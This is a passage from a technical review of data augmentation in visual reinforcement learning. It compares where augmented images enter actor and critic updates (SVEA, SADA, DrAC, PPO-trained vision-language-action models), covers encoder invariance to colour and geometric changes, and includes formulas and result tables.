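In the one-dimensional example, the mean is 4/7 for the original and for both shifted bars. Averaging therefore removes the effect of the shift, along with the information about which way to push. Pooling is equivalent to a flattened layer that gives all positions the same weight, so a flattened network could in principle learn it. However, the task often requires information about position, which equal weights would discard.

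### The argument from the shared encoder

Almuzairee and colleagues use this difference to explain why SVEA, which applies strong augmentation only when it trains the critic, gives good results with new colours and poor ones with rotations. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The actor trains only on clean images.
2. It can therefore gain robustness only through the encoder that it shares with the critic.
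3. That encoder can become invariant to photometric changes but not to geometric ones.
4. So the actor may become robust to new colours but stays fragile to shifts and rotations.

The statement about the actor's training images is a fact about the algorithm, provided that images with the default small shift count as clean.

If the shared encoder f gives the same features for an image o and its altered version g(o), the actor receives identical input and must choose the same action. If the features differ, the actor receives input that was absent from its training. It could still respond correctly, because networks often generalise a little beyond their training data, but nothing in SVEA's training rewards it for doing so.

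Most of the dispute concerns the encoder's limits. Almuzairee and colleagues write that geometric transformations "will always induce changes" in a convolutional network's output. This can nearly be proved for shifts if the output is still a map of the image. Suppose f is perfectly equivariant, so that f(Tx) = T f(x) for every shift T, and also invariant, so that f(Tx) = f(x). Then T f(x) = f(x), so the map looks the same after any shift. It must therefore have the same value at every position, which means it contains no information about where anything is. The proof no longer applies once the encoder includes pooling or another layer that combines positions.

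When the observations are recoloured, the critic's loss depends on Q(f(g(o)), a), the output of the encoder and the critic's own layers together. Training can therefore reduce the loss either by making the encoder ignore the new colours or by making the critic's later layers compensate for them. The actor doesn't share those later layers, so it doesn't benefit from any robustness in them.

The same reasoning applies to geometric changes. Even if an encoder could learn to ignore rotations, training puts little pressure on it to do so if the critic's later layers can correct for them. The argument therefore requires only that encoders trained this way do not become invariant to geometric changes, not that they cannot.

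### Evidence from actions and embeddings

To test the explanation, Almuzairee and colleagues compared the actions that trained agents chose for clean images and for altered versions of the same images. The SVEA agent's critic had been trained with every kind of augmentation, but the agent's actions still varied much more under geometric changes than under photometric ones. This is direct evidence about the actor, whose behaviour the explanation is meant to account for, but it doesn't identify the cause. A large change in action could come from large changes in the features or from an actor that is too sensitive to small ones.

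Scores on the six simulated tasks suggest that the barrier is partial. Under the milder shifts, SVEA averaged 435 points and an agent without strong augmentation averaged 307. Under the milder rotations, the averages were 294 and 247. SVEA's actor evidently gained some tolerance of shifts through the encoder, and less of rotations, as one would expect from a network whose filters keep their shape under shifts but not under rotations. However, the differences between tasks are large, and the score on the ball-in-cup task fell under mild shifts.

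The other evidence comes from t-SNE plots that Almuzairee and colleagues made of the encoder's features on the walking task. The method places points on a page so that close neighbours in the feature space tend to stay close. Features of photometrically altered images largely overlapped those of training images, while features of rotated and shifted images formed separate groups.

The overlap means that the actor receives features close to those it trained on. The gaps are harder to interpret because t-SNE does not preserve distances between groups, so a wide gap in the plot can correspond to a small difference in the features. The plot also does not show whether a difference affects the actor's output.

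Almuzairee and colleagues describe the same general pattern for their method, SADA, whose agent walks well in rotated images. SADA also trains the actor on augmented images. An actor can evidently learn to give the same action for features that lie far apart, so invariance in the encoder is one way to achieve robustness but not a requirement. The plots support the narrower claim that an actor trained only on clean images has not been trained to do this.

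### Encoders that tolerate shifts

Recent work on pooling by Trumpp and colleagues shows how much the encoder's design matters. They meant to remove unneeded weights throughout an Impala-CNN, but a programming mistake removed nearly all of them from the layer after flattening, and the agent still played well. They then replaced flattening with global average pooling and trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. The largest pooled network scored 17 per cent higher on new levels than the largest flattened one, with 35 per cent fewer parameters.

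To measure sensitivity to position, researchers moved the player and the other characters together across a stationary background and added up the changes in the action probabilities. In Bigfish, a game about eating smaller fish, the flattened network's choices changed substantially, while the pooled network's were much more stable. Taking the maximum of each channel instead of the mean helped less. Averaging within each quarter of the image, which preserves rough position, gave an intermediate result.

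An agent can play without knowing where things are in the image, probably because each number in the last map summarises a large region. Such a number can encode that a small fish is to the right of the player. Average pooling discards where the fish and player are in the image but can preserve relations like this one.

The benefit also depends on the game. In Coinrun and Ninja, the camera follows the player, so a fixed position in the image has a fixed meaning, such as "just ahead of the player". In these games, the flattened network did better early in training on the easy levels. On the hard levels this advantage faded, and the pooled network finished ahead. Averaging by quarters matched the flattened network in games with a following camera and beat it in the others.

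Pooling may raise scores for reasons other than shift tolerance. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found similar gains on Atari games and attributed them to a smaller and better structured connection between the encoder and the layers after it. In their experiments, large networks that flattened the encoder's output had many inactive units in the next layer, and pooling reduced the number. They did not test how the agents responded to shifted images. The sensitivity maps are therefore better evidence of shift tolerance, although Trumpp and colleagues present them for only one game.

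Pooling inside the encoder, rather than at its end, helps mainly with small shifts. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) describes an Atari encoder that reduces the image with max-pooling instead of strided convolutions, but still flattens the result. Taking the strongest response in a neighbourhood makes the encoder less likely to miss an edge after a small shift. But the next layer has separate weights for each position, so larger shifts still change its output.

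### Networks built for rotation

Averaging over positions does not remove the effect of rotation, because a rotated object also activates different filters. An equivariant network therefore applies each filter in several orientations, in the simplest case at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. When the image makes a quarter turn, the response map turns with it and the four channels exchange places in a fixed order. Later layers can preserve this order or average over the four channels to obtain an invariant output.

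This design suits reinforcement learning on a table seen from above. When the whole scene rotates, the action must rotate with it, but the rotated action has the same value as the original. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds in both properties, with a rotation-invariant critic and a rotation-equivariant actor. One network encodes the state and action, and another encodes the goal. When the scene and goal rotate together, the features of both networks cycle through their channels in step, so comparing them gives the same value. The encoder's features change under rotation, as Almuzairee and colleagues would predict, but in a known way that the rest of the network can use.

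Switching from convolutions to transformers does not guarantee a consistent response to rotation. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and adds a learned code to each patch for its position in the grid. Rotating the image changes both the contents of the patches and their positions, and the learned codes need not change correspondingly.

*EquiVLA* (2026) measured how rotation affects GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model, by turning the overhead image in steps of 45 degrees across 500 simulated observations. It compared the model's action for each turned scene with the original action turned by the same angle. The mismatch between them grew steadily up to 180 degrees. Replacing the part of the model that produces actions with an equivariant network cut this error by a factor of 9.3. Some error remained because the model still used an ordinary visual encoder, which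 gave inconsistent features for rotated images.

A cheaper approach leaves the policy's architecture alone and turns the image before the policy sees it. A small network estimates the rotation g of the image I relative to a standard orientation and supplies the policy with g⁻¹I. If someone turns the image by a further h, a consistent estimate becomes hg, and the policy receives

(hg)⁻¹hI = g⁻¹I,

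the same picture as before. The guarantee is only as good as the estimate, and a symmetrical scene may not have a unique answer.

In *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation*, Batra and Sukhatme (2025) used this method on a policy they had designed to withstand changes in appearance. Its encoder represents an image as a list of separate values and pulls each towards values from training, so it can represent an unfamiliar colour much like a familiar one. After someone turned on the overhead lights, a real arm running the imitation-learning version of the policy picked up a cube in 85 per cent of 20 trials, compared with 15 and 0 per cent for two standard imitation methods.

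The design gave no comparable protection against rotation. In simulation, the reinforcement-learning version succeeded 98 per cent of the time on upright images and 1.8 per cent on images rotated in steps of 45 degrees. After Batra and Sukhatme added the small equivariant network and fine-tuned the policy for at most 15 minutes, success on the rotated images rose to 97.4 per cent. The imitation version improved from 3.8 to 76.9 per cent, but reached only 45.6 per cent when the steps were 15 degrees. Each fine-tuned policy was tested only on the set of angles it had trained on, so these results do not show how it would handle the angles in between.

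Conversely, a remedy for geometry may do little for appearance. Deng and colleagues used quarter turns to align the images for π0.5, then turned the resulting actions back. A score for approaching the right object rose from 73.2 to 82.6 on tasks like those in training, but only from 60.1 to 61.9 with new textures. However, they did not test the policies on deliberately rotated images, and turning the picture matches a turn of the table exactly only if the camera looks straight down. The gains may therefore come partly from easier learning, as well as from consistency under rotation.

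These designs contradict the claim that an encoder can't become invariant to geometry, if "encoder" means any network that turns an image into features. The claim could still hold for the ordinary flattened encoders that Almuzairee and colleagues tested. Such an encoder could learn approximate invariance from enough altered images, but its design doesn't help it do so, and the critic may reach a low loss without that invariance.

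### How colour changes move the features

An encoder may be able to learn to ignore colours, but it doesn't do so automatically. Zelezetsky and colleagues trained an agent on a simple side-scrolling platform game with only one visual style, froze its encoder and recorded the encoder's 256 output features under two sets of conditions. In the first, they varied the agent's position and the obstacles but kept the visual style fixed. In the second, they kept the state of the game fixed and separately tested new backgrounds, moving shapes that resembled the agent, and a new look for the agent.

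They applied principal component analysis to the first recording. This method finds perpendicular directions in the feature space and orders them by how much the features vary along each. The first direction accounted for about 60 per cent of the variance, and the first ten for more than 88 per cent. For each direction i, let Δμᵢ be the difference between the average features in the two recordings. The share of the total movement that lies in the first K directions is

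E(K) = Σ_{i≤K} (Δμᵢ)² / Σᵢ (Δμᵢ)².

For K = 10, the share was 87.5 per cent with new backgrounds, and 96.1 and 85.2 per cent in the other two tests. The new appearance mostly moved the features along directions in which they already varied during training.

Part of this concentration comes from the experiment's design, because a single fixed game state usually differs from the average training state even if its colours do not change, and that difference also tends to lie along the leading directions. Zelezetsky and colleagues also ran a check that avoids this problem. They performed a separate principal component analysis on the altered images and compared the spaces spanned by the first 100 directions of each recording. The two spaces were closely aligned, with cosines of about 0.995 or higher for roughly the first 30 angles between them. Changes in appearance had therefore created few important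 new directions.

This helps explain why colour changes can disrupt a policy even though its encoder could learn to ignore them. The leading directions come from a recording in which position and layout varied, so they probably carry information the policy uses. A new background can then push the features towards values that normally indicate a different situation, much as inverting the bar in the example gave the same responses as shifting it.

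The remedy that Zelezetsky and colleagues propose, Latent Space Perturbation, adds noise along these directions while the policy trains:

ẑ = z + Σᵢ pᵢ √λᵢ εᵢ vᵢ.

Here z is the feature vector, vᵢ is a leading direction, λᵢ is the variance along it and εᵢ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The strength pᵢ is a fraction of the usual spread in that direction. The method perturbs one to four directions, depending on the benchmark, and leaves the images and the encoder's design unchanged. The policy learns to act well when its features are somewhat displaced.

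In the platform game, the noise raised the average reward under altered appearances by up to 20 per cent. A maximum strength of about 0.9 worked best. Weaker noise helped less, and stronger noise started to destroy useful information. Equal noise in all directions made the agent perform worse than no noise, which supports the view that the direction matters. On a simulated door-opening task for a robot arm, the method raised the average reward under altered visuals from 13 to about 20. The noise also improved the final results on all five Procgen games tested. But the test levels in Procgen have new layouts as well as new visuals, and the researchers chose the strength and timing of the noise separately for each game.

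This pattern does not hold for all photometric changes. With video backgrounds, a convolutional encoder trained on the task still kept 94 to 98 per cent of the average feature movement within its first ten directions. DINOv2, a general-purpose vision transformer not trained on the task, showed a similar pattern under mild changes, but strong changes moved its features into other directions. Inverting the colours also moved the platform-game encoder's features into other directions, and the added noise helped less.

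None of these tests shifted or rotated the image. They show that many appearance changes have a simple structure in the feature space, but they don't show whether geometric changes do too. Running the same measurements on rotated images would test the explanation of Almuzairee and colleagues more directly than their t-SNE plots, because principal components allow distances to be compared.

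## How augmenting the actor or the critic decides which robustness is gained

An actor-critic agent uses images at four points in each update, and a designer can supply a clean or an altered image at each of them. The critic estimates the value of the stored action from the current image o. The target network and the actor use the next image o′ to compute the target. In the actor's own update, the actor chooses an action from o, and the critic judges that action, also from o. This choice separated the two agents with opposite strengths described at the start. (Images with only the weak default shift still count as clean.)

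### Why altering every image destabilises Q-learning

Naive augmentation alters the image at all four points. With a random alteration g, the target becomes

y = r + γ Q̄(f(g(o′)), a′),

where the actor also has to choose a′ from the altered image. Suppose the reward is 1 and the target network rates the next situation at 50 from the clean image, 60 under one recolouring and 30 under another. The same stored transition then has a target of 50.5, 60.4 or 30.7, depending only on the random draw.

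In *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) attribute instability to these noisy targets and to over-regularisation. Over-regularisation arises because learning a task from clean images is already difficult, and while the critic still has large errors, the altered images dominate its gradient and spoil its estimates for clean images too. When the researchers altered the input of fully trained DrQ agents, random convolution and random overlay changed the value estimates greatly, and even the small shift used in training changed them slightly.

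Noise alone should slow learning without misdirecting it. For an estimate Q and a random target y, the average squared error is

E[(Q − y)²] = (Q − E[y])² + Var(y),

and the variance term doesn't depend on Q. A consistent error is more serious. If altered images make every target too low by b, the next targets inherit the error, and it grows to

b(1 + γ + γ² + …) = b/(1 − γ),

or 100b when γ is 0.99. Hu, Jiang and Weng (2024), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found something closer to this second problem. Random convolution in the target added little variance, but the trained critic had a much larger bias. They point out that a shift of a few pixels has a finite number of versions, while random convolution has infinitely many, so the critic needs more updates to learn to treat them alike. Training with more updates per step did help.

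Hansen and colleagues compared the possible remedies in an ablation on the walking task. They used random convolution as the strong augmentation and averaged each score over five training runs with different random seeds.

| Images used in training | Score in the training scene | Score with new colours |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only (DrQ) | 892 | 520 |
| Altered only, altered target | 560 | 569 |
| Altered only, clean target | 596 | 569 |
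| Clean and altered mixed, altered target | 872 | 605 |
| Clean and altered mixed, clean target (SVEA) | 833 | 760 |

Mixing clean and altered images restored nearly all of the lost training score, while a clean target alone barely improved it, so over-regularisation looks like the main reason for poor training on this task. With mixed images, the clean target seems to raise the score on new colours from 605 to 760, but each score has a standard deviation of nearly 150, and five runs are too few to be sure.

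### SVEA: altered images for the critic's current estimate

SVEA combines both remedies and keeps altered images away from the actor. One update works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of transitions (o, a, r, o′) from the replay buffer.
2. Update the actor on the clean images, without letting its gradient change the encoder.
3. Compute the target y = r + γ Q̄(f(o′), a′) from the clean next image.
4. Make an altered copy g(o) of each current image, and give both copies the same action and target.
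5. Update the encoder and critic to reduce the loss below.
6. Move the target network slightly towards the current one.

The critic's loss gives equal weight to the two copies:

L_Q = ½ (Q(f(o), a) − y)² + ½ (Q(f(g(o)), a) − y)².

If the target is 50 and the critic estimates 48 from the clean image and 30 from the altered one, the loss is ½ × 4 + ½ × 400 = 202. Almost all of the loss comes from the altered image, so the update mainly pulls the estimate for that image towards 50. Including the clean image keeps its estimate from drifting.

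The actor can gain robustness only through the shared encoder, because its own loss contains no altered image:

L_π = −Q(f(o), π(f(o))).

(Soft actor-critic adds a term that rewards varied actions, which these formulas omit.)

Hansen and colleagues trained agents on five simulated control tasks, again with five seeds each. With new colours, SVEA with random convolution averaged 895 points, compared with 603 for DrQ. The type of augmentation still mattered: with videos in the background, SVEA averaged 848 with random overlay and 687 with random convolution. SVEA also learned faster than naive augmentation in 27 of 30 task-augmentation combinations. DrQ could match SVEA's learning speed by averaging over more altered copies, but training then took about six times as long.

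In a simulated cube-pushing task for a robot arm, naive random convolution succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts in the training scene, compared with 76 per cent for DrQ and 72 per cent for SVEA. Across 25 altered scenes, the rates were 12, 26 and 48 per cent respectively. The camera position, colours, lighting and background all varied together in these scenes, so the gain can't be attributed specifically to photometric or geometric robustness.

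### SADA: altered images for the actor too

SADA, which stands for Stabilized Actor-Critic under Data Augmentation, keeps SVEA's critic loss and its clean target but changes the actor's loss to

L_π = −½ [Q(f(o), π(f(o))) + Q(f(o), π(f(g(o))))].

In the second term, the actor chooses an action from the altered image and the critic evaluates it using the clean one. If the altered image shows the walker upside down, the actor has to produce joint torques that the critic would score highly for the upright image. Only the critic's loss updates the encoder, as in SVEA, so the actor's own layers have to handle the rotated features.

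A result from Hu and colleagues helps explain why the critic should judge from the clean image. Soft actor-critic in effect pulls the policy towards a distribution set by the critic,

p(a | o) ∝ exp(Q(f(o), a)/T),

where the temperature T controls how varied the actions are. If the critic judges from g(o) instead, the actor's choices for g(o) move towards p(a | g(o)). Hu and colleagues prove that this makes the policy invariant when the critic is already invariant. Early in training it isn't, so the actor would learn different behaviour for the clean and altered images. SADA avoids this condition because the same clean estimate sets the aim for both.

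### Seven agents compared

Almuzairee and colleagues compared augmentation placements on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: walking, standing, running with a simulated cheetah, spinning an object with a finger, swinging up a pole and catching a ball in a cup. Every agent trained for one million steps, with five seeds per task. All agents except DrQ drew from the same six strong augmentations: shift, rotation, convolution, overlay, rotation followed by shift, and convolution followed by overlay. The scores below are averages over six geometric and six photometric test conditions, all zero-shot.

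| Agent | Actor's update | Critic's update | Geometric | Photometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADA | Altered input, clean judgement | Altered estimate, clean target | 690 | 658 |
| Actor-only | Altered input, clean judgement | Clean | 655 | 432 |
| SVEA | Clean | Altered estimate, clean target | 232 | 527 |
| DrQ (weak shift only) | Clean | Clean | 184 | 322 |
| SADA with naive actor update | Everything altered | Altered estimate, clean target | 410 | 581 |
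| SADA with naive critic update | Altered input, clean judgement | Everything altered | 358 | 312 |
| Naive augmentation | Everything altered | Everything altered | 217 | 246 |

The top four agents cover every combination of a clean or altered actor input and a clean or altered critic estimate, so the effect of each change can be calculated twice. Altering the actor's input adds 471 geometric points when the critic's estimate is clean (from 184 to 655) and 458 when it is altered (from 232 to 690). The corresponding photometric gains are 110 and 131 points. Altering the critic's estimate adds 205 photometric points when the actor's input is clean and 226 when it is altered, but only 48 and 35 geometric points.

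The gains are nearly additive, as if they came from separate mechanisms. Geometric robustness comes overwhelmingly from altering the actor's images, while photometric robustness comes from altering either the actor's or the critic's, but more from the critic's. The actor-only agent is therefore robust to geometric changes but less robust to colour changes, and SVEA is the reverse. Even so, the actor-only agent scores 110 points more than DrQ in the photometric tests.

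SADA's actor with a naive critic update scores 358 and 312, well below the same actor with a critic trained without strong augmentation. Using altered images in the critic's target evidently did more harm than training the critic on them did good. Altering the image from which the critic evaluates the actor lowers the score by 280 points in the geometric tests but only 77 in the photometric ones. This fits Hu and colleagues' condition if the critic's errors are larger on rotated images than on recoloured ones, which would have to be measured separately.

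Results also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Under the harder shifts, naive augmentation scored 573 to SVEA's 13 on the finger task, but only 131 to SVEA's 674 on the ball-in-cup task. When naive training works at all, the actor can learn to tolerate shifts that SVEA doesn't handle.

Naive augmentation scored poorly partly because the augmentations were mixed. In a separate experiment, Almuzairee and colleagues trained agents on only the photometric augmentations. Naive augmentation averaged about 640 points across the six photometric conditions, and SVEA about 670. When agents trained on only the geometric augmentations, naive augmentation averaged about 460 across the geometric conditions, and SVEA about 330. Strong augmentations therefore do not always ruin naive training, and the full mixture seems to be much harder to learn than either family alone.

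Using unaugmented observations to compute the critic's targets and to evaluate the actor's actions also doesn't guarantee a successful run. When SADA trained only on geometric augmentations, its walking score under the easier rotations averaged 728 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 369. That wide a spread suggests that one run failed to learn the task.

The actor's input also matters in robot-arm tasks. Almuzairee and colleagues trained agents on five tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, including opening a door and putting a ball through a hoop, with shifts as the only strong augmentation. Average success on shifted images was 68 per cent for SADA, 50 per cent for naive augmentation, 30 per cent for SVEA and 2 per cent for DrQ. Naive augmentation, which trains the actor on shifted images, did better than SVEA, which does not, even though SVEA's training is more stable.

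### Why the actor-only agent struggles with colour

The encoder probably explains the actor-only agent's weakness. Only the critic's loss updates the encoder, and this agent's critic receives only clean images. Training therefore never adapts the encoder to recoloured or blended images, and the actor must use whatever features the encoder produces for them.

A rotated walker in familiar colours still has edges and contrasts like those the filters learned to detect. Rotation changes the features, but they may still encode the joint angles, and the actor's own layers can learn to use them in their new form. Blending the picture with an unrelated photograph adds many edges that the filters have not learned to ignore, so the features may no longer encode the joint angles in a form the actor can recover.

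This explanation is inferred from how gradients flow through the agent, and the published scores do not test it. One could test it directly by freezing the encoder of a trained actor-only agent, giving it rotated and recoloured images of known simulator states, and training a small network to predict the joint angles from its features. If the explanation is right, the predictions should be accurate for rotated images and poor for recoloured ones. With SADA's encoder, they should be accurate for both.

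Another possible explanation is that the actor-only agent handles its training augmentations well but fails to generalise from them to the photometric tests. The geometric tests use shifts and rotations, the same operations as the training augmentations, whereas the photometric tests use new scene colours and background videos, which random convolution and overlay only approximate. Scoring the agent on convolved and overlaid images would help to separate the two explanations, since high scores would rule out unreadable features as the main problem. SADA reaches 658 with the same photometric augmentations, but this does not rule out a failure to generalise in the actor-only agent, because an encoder trained on them may generalise better than the actor's later layers do.

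### Altered images break PPO's probability ratio

SADA's rule for the actor depends on a critic that can evaluate any proposed action. PPO, the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning with large robot policies, works differently. Its critic V(o) estimates the future reward from a situation without considering a particular action. The policy acts for a while, and the algorithm then calculates an advantage Â for each action it took, which is positive if the outcome was better than the critic expected. PPO makes actions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, using the ratio

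w = π(a | o) / π_old(a | o)

between an action's current probability and its probability when the policy took it. For each action, PPO maximises

min(w Â, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â),

where the clip function limits w to the range from 0.8 to 1.2 if ε has its common value of 0.2. Once a good action has become more than 20 per cent likelier, or a bad one more than 20 per cent less likely, the gradient for that action is zero. This keeps each update small.

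Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that naive augmentation makes this ratio meaningless. The policy chose its actions from clean images, so altering the stored images changes only the numerator:

w = π(a | g(o)) / π_old(a | o).

Before the first update the two policies are identical, so w should be exactly 1. But if the action has probability 0.5 given the clean image and 0.1 given the altered one, w is 0.2. PPO then gives no gradient if the action was bad, because its probability appears to have fallen enough already. If the action was good, the gradient shrinks to a fifth.

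The opposite error can be more damaging. As long as the old policy gives every action some probability, the ratios average exactly 1 before the first update:

Σₐ π_old(a | o) × π(a | g(o)) / π_old(a | o) = Σₐ π(a | g(o)) = 1.

Many small ratios must therefore come with a few large ones. If a bad action has a ratio of 2.5, the clipping rule does not limit that ratio, so the push away from the action is 2.5 times as strong as it should be.

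The remedy from Raileanu and colleagues, called DrAC, calculates PPO's objective entirely from clean images and adds two penalties that use altered ones:

J = J_PPO − c [KL(π(o) ‖ π(g(o))) + (V(o) − V(g(o)))²].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and c sets the strength of the penalties. The actor learns to respond to the altered image as it does to the clean one, but the altered image is never used to compute the ratio.

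DrAC was tested on the 16 Procgen games with ten seeds, using the best augmentation for each game. Its test score was 138, relative to 100 for ordinary PPO. It scored 127 with only the actor's penalty and 115 with only the critic's. Naive augmentation makes PPO's probability ratio wrong but still scored 131, so this error does not always ruin training. On three games with greyscale or random convolution, however, naive augmentation did much worse than PPO without augmentation, while DrAC did about as well as PPO or better.

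### When augmenting the actor made robot policies collapse

SADA's advice appears to fail for large pretrained policies. In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) used PPO to further train two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, that had already learned ten simulated tabletop tasks from demonstrations. Training ran for up to 300 rounds of 512 episodes each. The robot always acted on clean images, and only the training updates used augmented ones, made by random overlay with equal weights.

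They then tested the models on 1,662 altered versions of the tasks, with changes in texture, lighting, object layout, camera viewpoint or sensor noise. The table shows the average success rates in per cent.

| Images altered for | π0.5, training tasks | π0.5, altered scenes | GR00T N1.5, altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PPO training | 78.8 | 56.7 | 27.0 |
| Neither | 93.2 | 73.9 | 66.0 |
| Critic only | 98.0 | 81.7 | 66.0 |
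| Actor only | 11.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both models failed almost completely whenever the actor received altered images, though Grooten and Vanschoren stopped three of these four runs early and report their scores after 100 rounds. When only the critic received altered images, π0.5 improved by 7.8 points in the altered scenes. More than two-thirds of that gain came from tests with sensor noise, where success rose from 40.7 to 67.8 per cent, and most of the rest came from tests with moved cameras. Success with altered textures and lighting could hardly improve, since PPO without augmentation already succeeded in at least 95 per cent of those tests. GR00T N1.5 gained nothing on average from overlay but did gain from random shifts.

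The critic can't have helped π0.5 in the way it helps an SVEA agent. Grooten and Vanschoren froze the backbone, the pretrained part of the model that processes images and language, and trained only the part that produces actions and a new critic attached to the backbone's features. The critic's gradient therefore never changed the features that the actor used. Its influence on the actor came through the advantage. With

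δ_t = r_t + γ V(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t),

the advantage at time t is

Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …,

where λ, here 0.95, reduces the weight of later steps. If V rates a nearly completed grasp too low, the step that led there looks worse than it was, and PPO discourages it. A critic trained on varied images may make fewer such mistakes.

Grooten and Vanschoren attribute the whole gain to this route, and π0.5's higher success on the training tasks supports the idea that its actor received better feedback. But the explanation is incomplete. The robot acted on clean images, so the values in the advantage were presumably computed from clean images too. The critic's tolerance of overlays would then help the actor only if it also made the critic more accurate on clean images, and it isn't obvious why that accuracy would help the actor so much with sensor noise. A useful control would be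 to regularise the critic by a non-visual method, such as randomly switching off some of its units, and see whether the actor gains as much.

GR00T N1.5 is a less clear case. In the published settings, its critic takes features from the action-producing part as input. Unless the code blocks the gradient there, the critic's loss could also change layers that the actor uses.

Each configuration was trained only once, which leaves the gain of 7.8 points less certain than the collapse. The collapse occurred in two models and under two placements, and success fell to almost zero in nearly every case, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For the gain, Grooten and Vanschoren evaluated one π0.5 model twice and found a difference of only 0.06 points, but this measures the noise in testing, not the variation between training runs. All seven versions of π0.5 with critic-only augmentation beat the unaugmented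 one, scoring between 75.9 and 81.7 per cent, but all seven were compared with the same baseline run, which may have scored low by chance. On camera changes and sensor noise, the baseline was ahead for much of the middle of training, by as much as 12 points after 200 rounds, and critic-only augmentation overtook it only in the last quarter.

### What could reconcile the two results

Grooten and Vanschoren think that the altered images made the actor produce too many bad actions, so that PPO clipped too many updates. They measured a higher share of clipped updates and larger policy changes when the actor's images were altered. The robot never acted on altered images, though, so the faulty ratio that Raileanu and colleagues described is a more exact explanation. It also suggests why a VLA might suffer more than a game-playing agent. These VLAs output chunks of five actions, and PPO calculates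 one ratio for each chunk. If an overlay makes each action 30 per cent less likely, the ratio falls to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17.

SADA's actor has no such ratio. It outputs a new action for the altered image, and the critic evaluates that action. SADA also trains the actor on clean and altered images together, whereas Grooten and Vanschoren trained their augmented actors only on altered ones. Their experiment is therefore closer to naive actor augmentation than to SADA's version.

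Peng and colleagues' results suggest that these details matter more than the size of the model. They also trained π0.5 with PPO and altered images, as described earlier, but their training raised success. They used the altered images only in a separate penalty, not in the ratio. This penalty holds the policy's response to the altered image fixed and adjusts its response to the original, which suits their method because the altered image is the one without clutter. DrAC's penalty adjusts the response to the altered image instead.

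| Method | Algorithm | How altered images enter the actor's update | Does the actor also train on clean or original images? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADA | Soft actor-critic | The actor proposes an action, and the critic judges it from the clean image | Yes | Large gains in both families |
| DrAC | PPO | Separate penalty | Yes | Better than naive augmentation |
| Peng and colleagues | PPO | Separate penalty | Yes | Gains in changed scenes |
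| Grooten and Vanschoren, altered actor | PPO | Inside the probability ratio | No | Collapse |

The three successful methods all use a clean or original image to evaluate the action. An actor may be able to train on altered images if the measure of how good or how likely its action is stays unaltered. This rule would fit all four results, but it is only a hypothesis because the experiments differ in other ways. SADA trains a small network from random weights, while Grooten and Vanschoren started from a competent policy that bad updates could destroy. Their frozen backbone also couldn't learn better features for blended images. Peng and colleagues used different tasks and milder alterations, which left the robot and target visible.

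A direct test would repeat Grooten and Vanschoren's training with the same frozen backbone and overlays, but calculate the ratio from clean images and use the altered ones only in a DrAC-style penalty. If training still collapsed, the frozen features or the strength of the overlay would be the likelier cause. A second run could keep altered images in the ratio but add an equal number of clean ones, to test whether the lack of clean images contributed. Designers who control the simulator can instead alter the scene while the robot acts. The policy then trains on the same images it used to choose its actions, so the ratio starts at 1, as it should.

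## Whether robustness to one kind of change costs robustness to the other

The actor-only agent and SVEA have opposite strengths, but SADA outscored both in both families of tests. The contrast therefore came from where the augmentation entered the algorithm, not from a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. Testing for a trade-off requires keeping the placement fixed and changing only the type of augmentation.

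### Three claims under one name

A trade-off between photometric and geometric robustness may mean any of three things. S_P(g) is the score on photometric tests of a policy trained with geometric augmentation, S_P(p) of one trained with photometric augmentation, S_P(gp) of one trained with both, and S_P(0) of one trained with neither.

| Claim | Meaning | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | Geometric augmentation does nothing for photometric robustness | S_P(g) = S_P(0) |
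| Interference | Geometric augmentation makes photometric robustness worse than no augmentation would | S_P(g) < S_P(0) |
| Dilution | Training on both gives less than the better one alone | S_P(gp) < the higher of S_P(g) and S_P(p) |

Swapping the two families gives the same claims about geometric robustness.

If robustness to one kind of change merely fails to transfer to the other, a designer loses nothing by training for one, but needs both kinds of augmentation. Interference would mean that training for one kind makes the policy less robust to the other. Dilution would mean that a policy trained on both kinds is less robust to each than a policy trained on that kind alone. This may happen because, in a fixed training time, a policy that trains on both kinds trains on each half as much. If so, longer training or a larger network might remove the effect.

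Dilution also doesn't imply interference. Each augmentation can help with both families while the combination still does worse than the better one alone.

Testing all three claims requires training four policies (0, g, p and gp) several times each and scoring them on both families. The claim of no transfer is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that a difference is absent. With five runs per policy and a standard deviation of 100 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 63, so a true gain of 100 points could easily go unnoticed.

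### Overlay and shift in two robot models

Grooten and Vanschoren come close to this design. They trained each of two vision-language-action models with PPO, comparing no augmentation with giving the critic images that had random overlays, random shifts, or both. The overlays had a strength of α = 0.5. The shifts moved the 224-by-224 image by up to 10 pixels, or 4.5 per cent of its width, about the same proportion as DrQ's four pixels in 84. They therefore compared a strong photometric augmentation with a weak geometric one.

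The table gives success rates in per cent on the 1,662 altered tasks, which come from a benchmark called LIBERO-Plus.

| Model | Augmentation | Textures | Lighting | Sensor noise | Camera | Layout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 95.0 | 95.9 | 40.7 | 45.7 | 92.2 | 73.9 |
| π0.5 | Overlay | 95.8 | 96.9 | 67.8 | 55.1 | 93.0 | 81.7 |
| π0.5 | Shift | 95.0 | 95.2 | 54.4 | 57.7 | 92.2 | 78.9 |
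| π0.5 | Both | 96.5 | 93.8 | 49.3 | 48.4 | 91.4 | 75.9 |
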